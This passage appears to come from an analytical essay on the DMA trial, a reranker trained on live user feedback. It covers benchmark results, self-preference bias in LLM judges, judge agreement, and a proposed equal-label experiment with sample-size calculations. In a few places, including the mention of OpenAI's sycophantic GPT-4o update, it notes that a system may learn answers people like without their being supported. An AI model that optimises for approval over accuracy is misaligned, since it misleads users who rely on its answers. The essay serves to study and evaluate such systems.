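Updating after about every 500 pieces of feedback gave 77.54% satisfaction, compared with 76.21% for weekly updates. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 1.33 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.9. Bai and colleagues report that weekly updating did worse when users' questions shifted, such as in weeks with product releases, but give no figures. The method of combining the scorers mattered more than the schedule. Distillation reached 77.34%, which is 4.55 points higher than the 72.79% from a simple weighted average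 of the scores, without any additional kind of feedback.

### Results on public benchmarks

The researchers also tested DMA on four public question sets, with Llama 2 7B generating the answers. This table gives Hit@1, which measures whether the top answer is correct, for DMA and its two closest competitors. FILCO filters the retrieved text before it goes to the generator, and KnowPAT trains the language model on preferences.

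| Benchmark | DMA | FILCO | KnowPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68.81 | 67.30 | 63.20 |
| HotpotQA | 33.92 | 32.70 | 29.00 |
| Natural Questions | 51.11 | 52.71 | 51.42 |
| WebQSP | 67.26 | 69.96 | 68.73 |

DMA led on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and FILCO led on the other two benchmarks. The winners by F1 were the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that learning from live feedback did not weaken the system's basic ability to find documents. They may be right, but they don't report the static reranker's scores on these questions, so readers can't confirm this from the table.

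### A model that judges its own answers

Qwen2-72B both wrote the answers and judged whether users were satisfied with them. Language models sometimes prefer their own work, though part of the apparent bias is uncertainty about hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by comparing how often a judge chose its own inferior answer with how often it chose another model's equally inferior answer. On general instructions, three small Qwen2.5 models showed no extra preference for their own answers, but the preference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion one and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. Qwen2-72B is larger than any of these, but it belongs to an earlier series, and the DMA trial did not ask it to compare its answers with another model's.

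This bias probably explains little of DMA's advantage. Qwen2-72B wrote the answers in both groups, so if it was equally lenient towards all of them, its leniency would raise both scores and mostly cancel out. Errors that the model can't recognise are a bigger concern. If it misreads a warranty page when it writes an answer, it may well rate the same answer as satisfactory when it acts as the judge.

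Bai and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators and report a Cohen's κ of 0.962. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labels would match half the time by chance, a κ of 0.962 means they matched about 98% of the time. Other studies of satisfaction have found much less agreement. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and LLM judges decided which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. The LLM judges agreed with people at a κ of 0.337, and people agreed with one another at only 0.189. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found closer agreement, from 0.74 to 0.85, on ratings of accuracy, clarity and satisfaction, but measured it with a different coefficient. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) suggests that language models may need adapting to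 the task before they can estimate satisfaction accurately.

Labelling one conversation is easier than choosing between two similar ones, which could account for some of the difference. Removing low-confidence labels before calculating agreement would also raise the figure, but the researchers don't say whether they did this, or how many sessions and annotators they used. If the figure is right, a judge that errs about 2% of the time could not have produced a 15-point gap, but it could have produced a 1.33-point gap if it made more errors in one direction for one of the two schedules. The published margins of error don't include this possible bias.

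Dropping uncertain labels could also distort the comparison. In an extreme hypothetical case, each group has 1,000 sessions, 700 of which should be labeled satisfied or neutral. If dropping uncertain labels removes 100 of those 700 sessions from the control group and 100 of the 300 dissatisfied sessions from the DMA group, reported satisfaction is 67% (600 of 900) for control and 78% (700 of 900) for DMA. Publishing the number of dropped labels in each group would largely resolve this concern.

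### Satisfaction without support

The judge's input included the questions and answers but not the documents. It could detect a customer repeating her question or complaining, but not that the answer cited another router's page. The human annotators' agreement with the judge doesn't show that either checked the facts. LLM judges may also reward a confident style. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes an earlier study by Wu and Aji, in which LLM judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

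DMA learned from what users copied, liked and preferred, and the trial then measured satisfaction. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar overlap between the training signal and the evaluation. DMA quite possibly improved support too, since better documents make correct answers easier to write, but the trial didn't measure support.

### Why the trial doesn't isolate repetition

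Unlike the static reranker, DMA received human feedback and was trained on the company's questions. It also used reinforcement learning and distillation. A reranker trained once on the company's documents might have achieved much of the 15.26-point gain.

None of the versions in the trial collected the same number of labels at the start and then stopped. The weekly schedule can't substitute for that comparison, because it also gave DMA repeated feedback on its recent output. The 1.33 points therefore measure the benefit of faster updates to a system that was already learning continually.

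### A test with equal numbers of labels

A fairer test would train three rerankers for 12 weeks. The numbers here are invented, apart from the batch size of 500, which follows DMA:

| Reranker | Human labels | Outputs that people judge | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | None | None | Automatic and fixed |
| One-off labels | 6,000 before training | The starting reranker's | Fitted once, then fixed |
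| Repeated labels | 500 a week for 12 weeks | The current reranker's | Refitted every week |

All three rerankers should begin with the same weights and use the same generator, questions and documents. They should also get the same number of policy updates and the same computing time, because otherwise the repeated version might win only by training more. Paid raters should supply the labels, since a team can't collect 12 weeks of user reactions in the first week. None of the rerankers should learn from users' later ratings, which would add labels outside the budget.

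The version without human labels still needs training on the company's questions. The reranker in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* learns from the results of a frozen answer model. It would make a stronger comparison than a static reranker, but it needs reference answers, and a live service has few of them. If people write new ones for the test, their work should count towards the label budget.

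Repeated labels may help because they cover the current policy's outputs, and because they cover the latest questions and documents. To separate these effects, the team could train a fourth reranker with 500 new labels a week on the starting reranker's outputs. If it did as well as the one with repeated labels, the benefit would come from fresh questions and documents, and the team wouldn't need to keep judging the latest policy.

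The team could also add a system that stores corrections without retraining, such as PatchRAG. Bang and colleagues, who developed it, tested it by adding prepared feedback at a single moment, so a trial with live users would be a new test. The team could change the warranty page in week six and ask reworded questions about it to measure how long each system takes to reflect the change.

After 12 weeks, the team should freeze every reranker and randomly assign each user to one. This is safer than assigning sessions, as the DMA trial did, because a customer who gets a bad answer from one system may be harder to please when she uses another. Raters who supplied none of the training labels should then judge the sessions without knowing which reranker was used. They should judge satisfaction from the conversation and separately check whether the cited passages support the answer. If repeated labels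 raise satisfaction but not support, the policy may only have learned to produce answers that people like.

### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a gain of 1.33 points, the difference between DMA's two schedules, when satisfaction is near 77%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of sessions for each reranker is

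n = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0133² ≈ 15,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the detectable gain means four times as many sessions. This table also gives the cost of judging the sessions for all three rerankers at the earlier price of $4 each:

| Gain to detect | Sessions per reranker | Judging cost for three |
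|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 | $3,400 |
| 5 points | 1,110 | $13,300 |
| 3 points | 3,100 | $37,200 |
| 1.33 points | 15,700 | $188,400 |

The repeated version might beat the one-off version by more or less than 1.33 points, so the team should choose the smallest gain that would justify organising weekly labelling. People could check whether answers are supported in 1,110 sessions per reranker, which would be enough to detect a 5-point change if about 77% of answers are supported. An LLM judge could rate satisfaction in the remaining sessions, once the team has tested the judge on sessions from its own system.

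These figures assume independent sessions. If each customer has four sessions and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 30% more sessions, or about 20,400 per reranker for the smallest gain. The team should also choose the comparison between one-off and repeated labels as the main one before the test, because testing several comparisons at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive.

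More sessions don't reduce the variation between training runs. Two rerankers trained in the same way can differ because of random choices made during training, so 15,700 sessions with one reranker of each kind would precisely compare only those two rerankers, not the methods used to train them. If such runs typically vary by 1 point, the difference between two of them varies by about 1.4, which is more than the gain the test is meant to find. Training five rerankers of each kind and dividing the sessions among them would reduce this to about 0.6. That would still bring the power well below 80%, so a team looking for a gain this small would need more training runs as well as more sessions.
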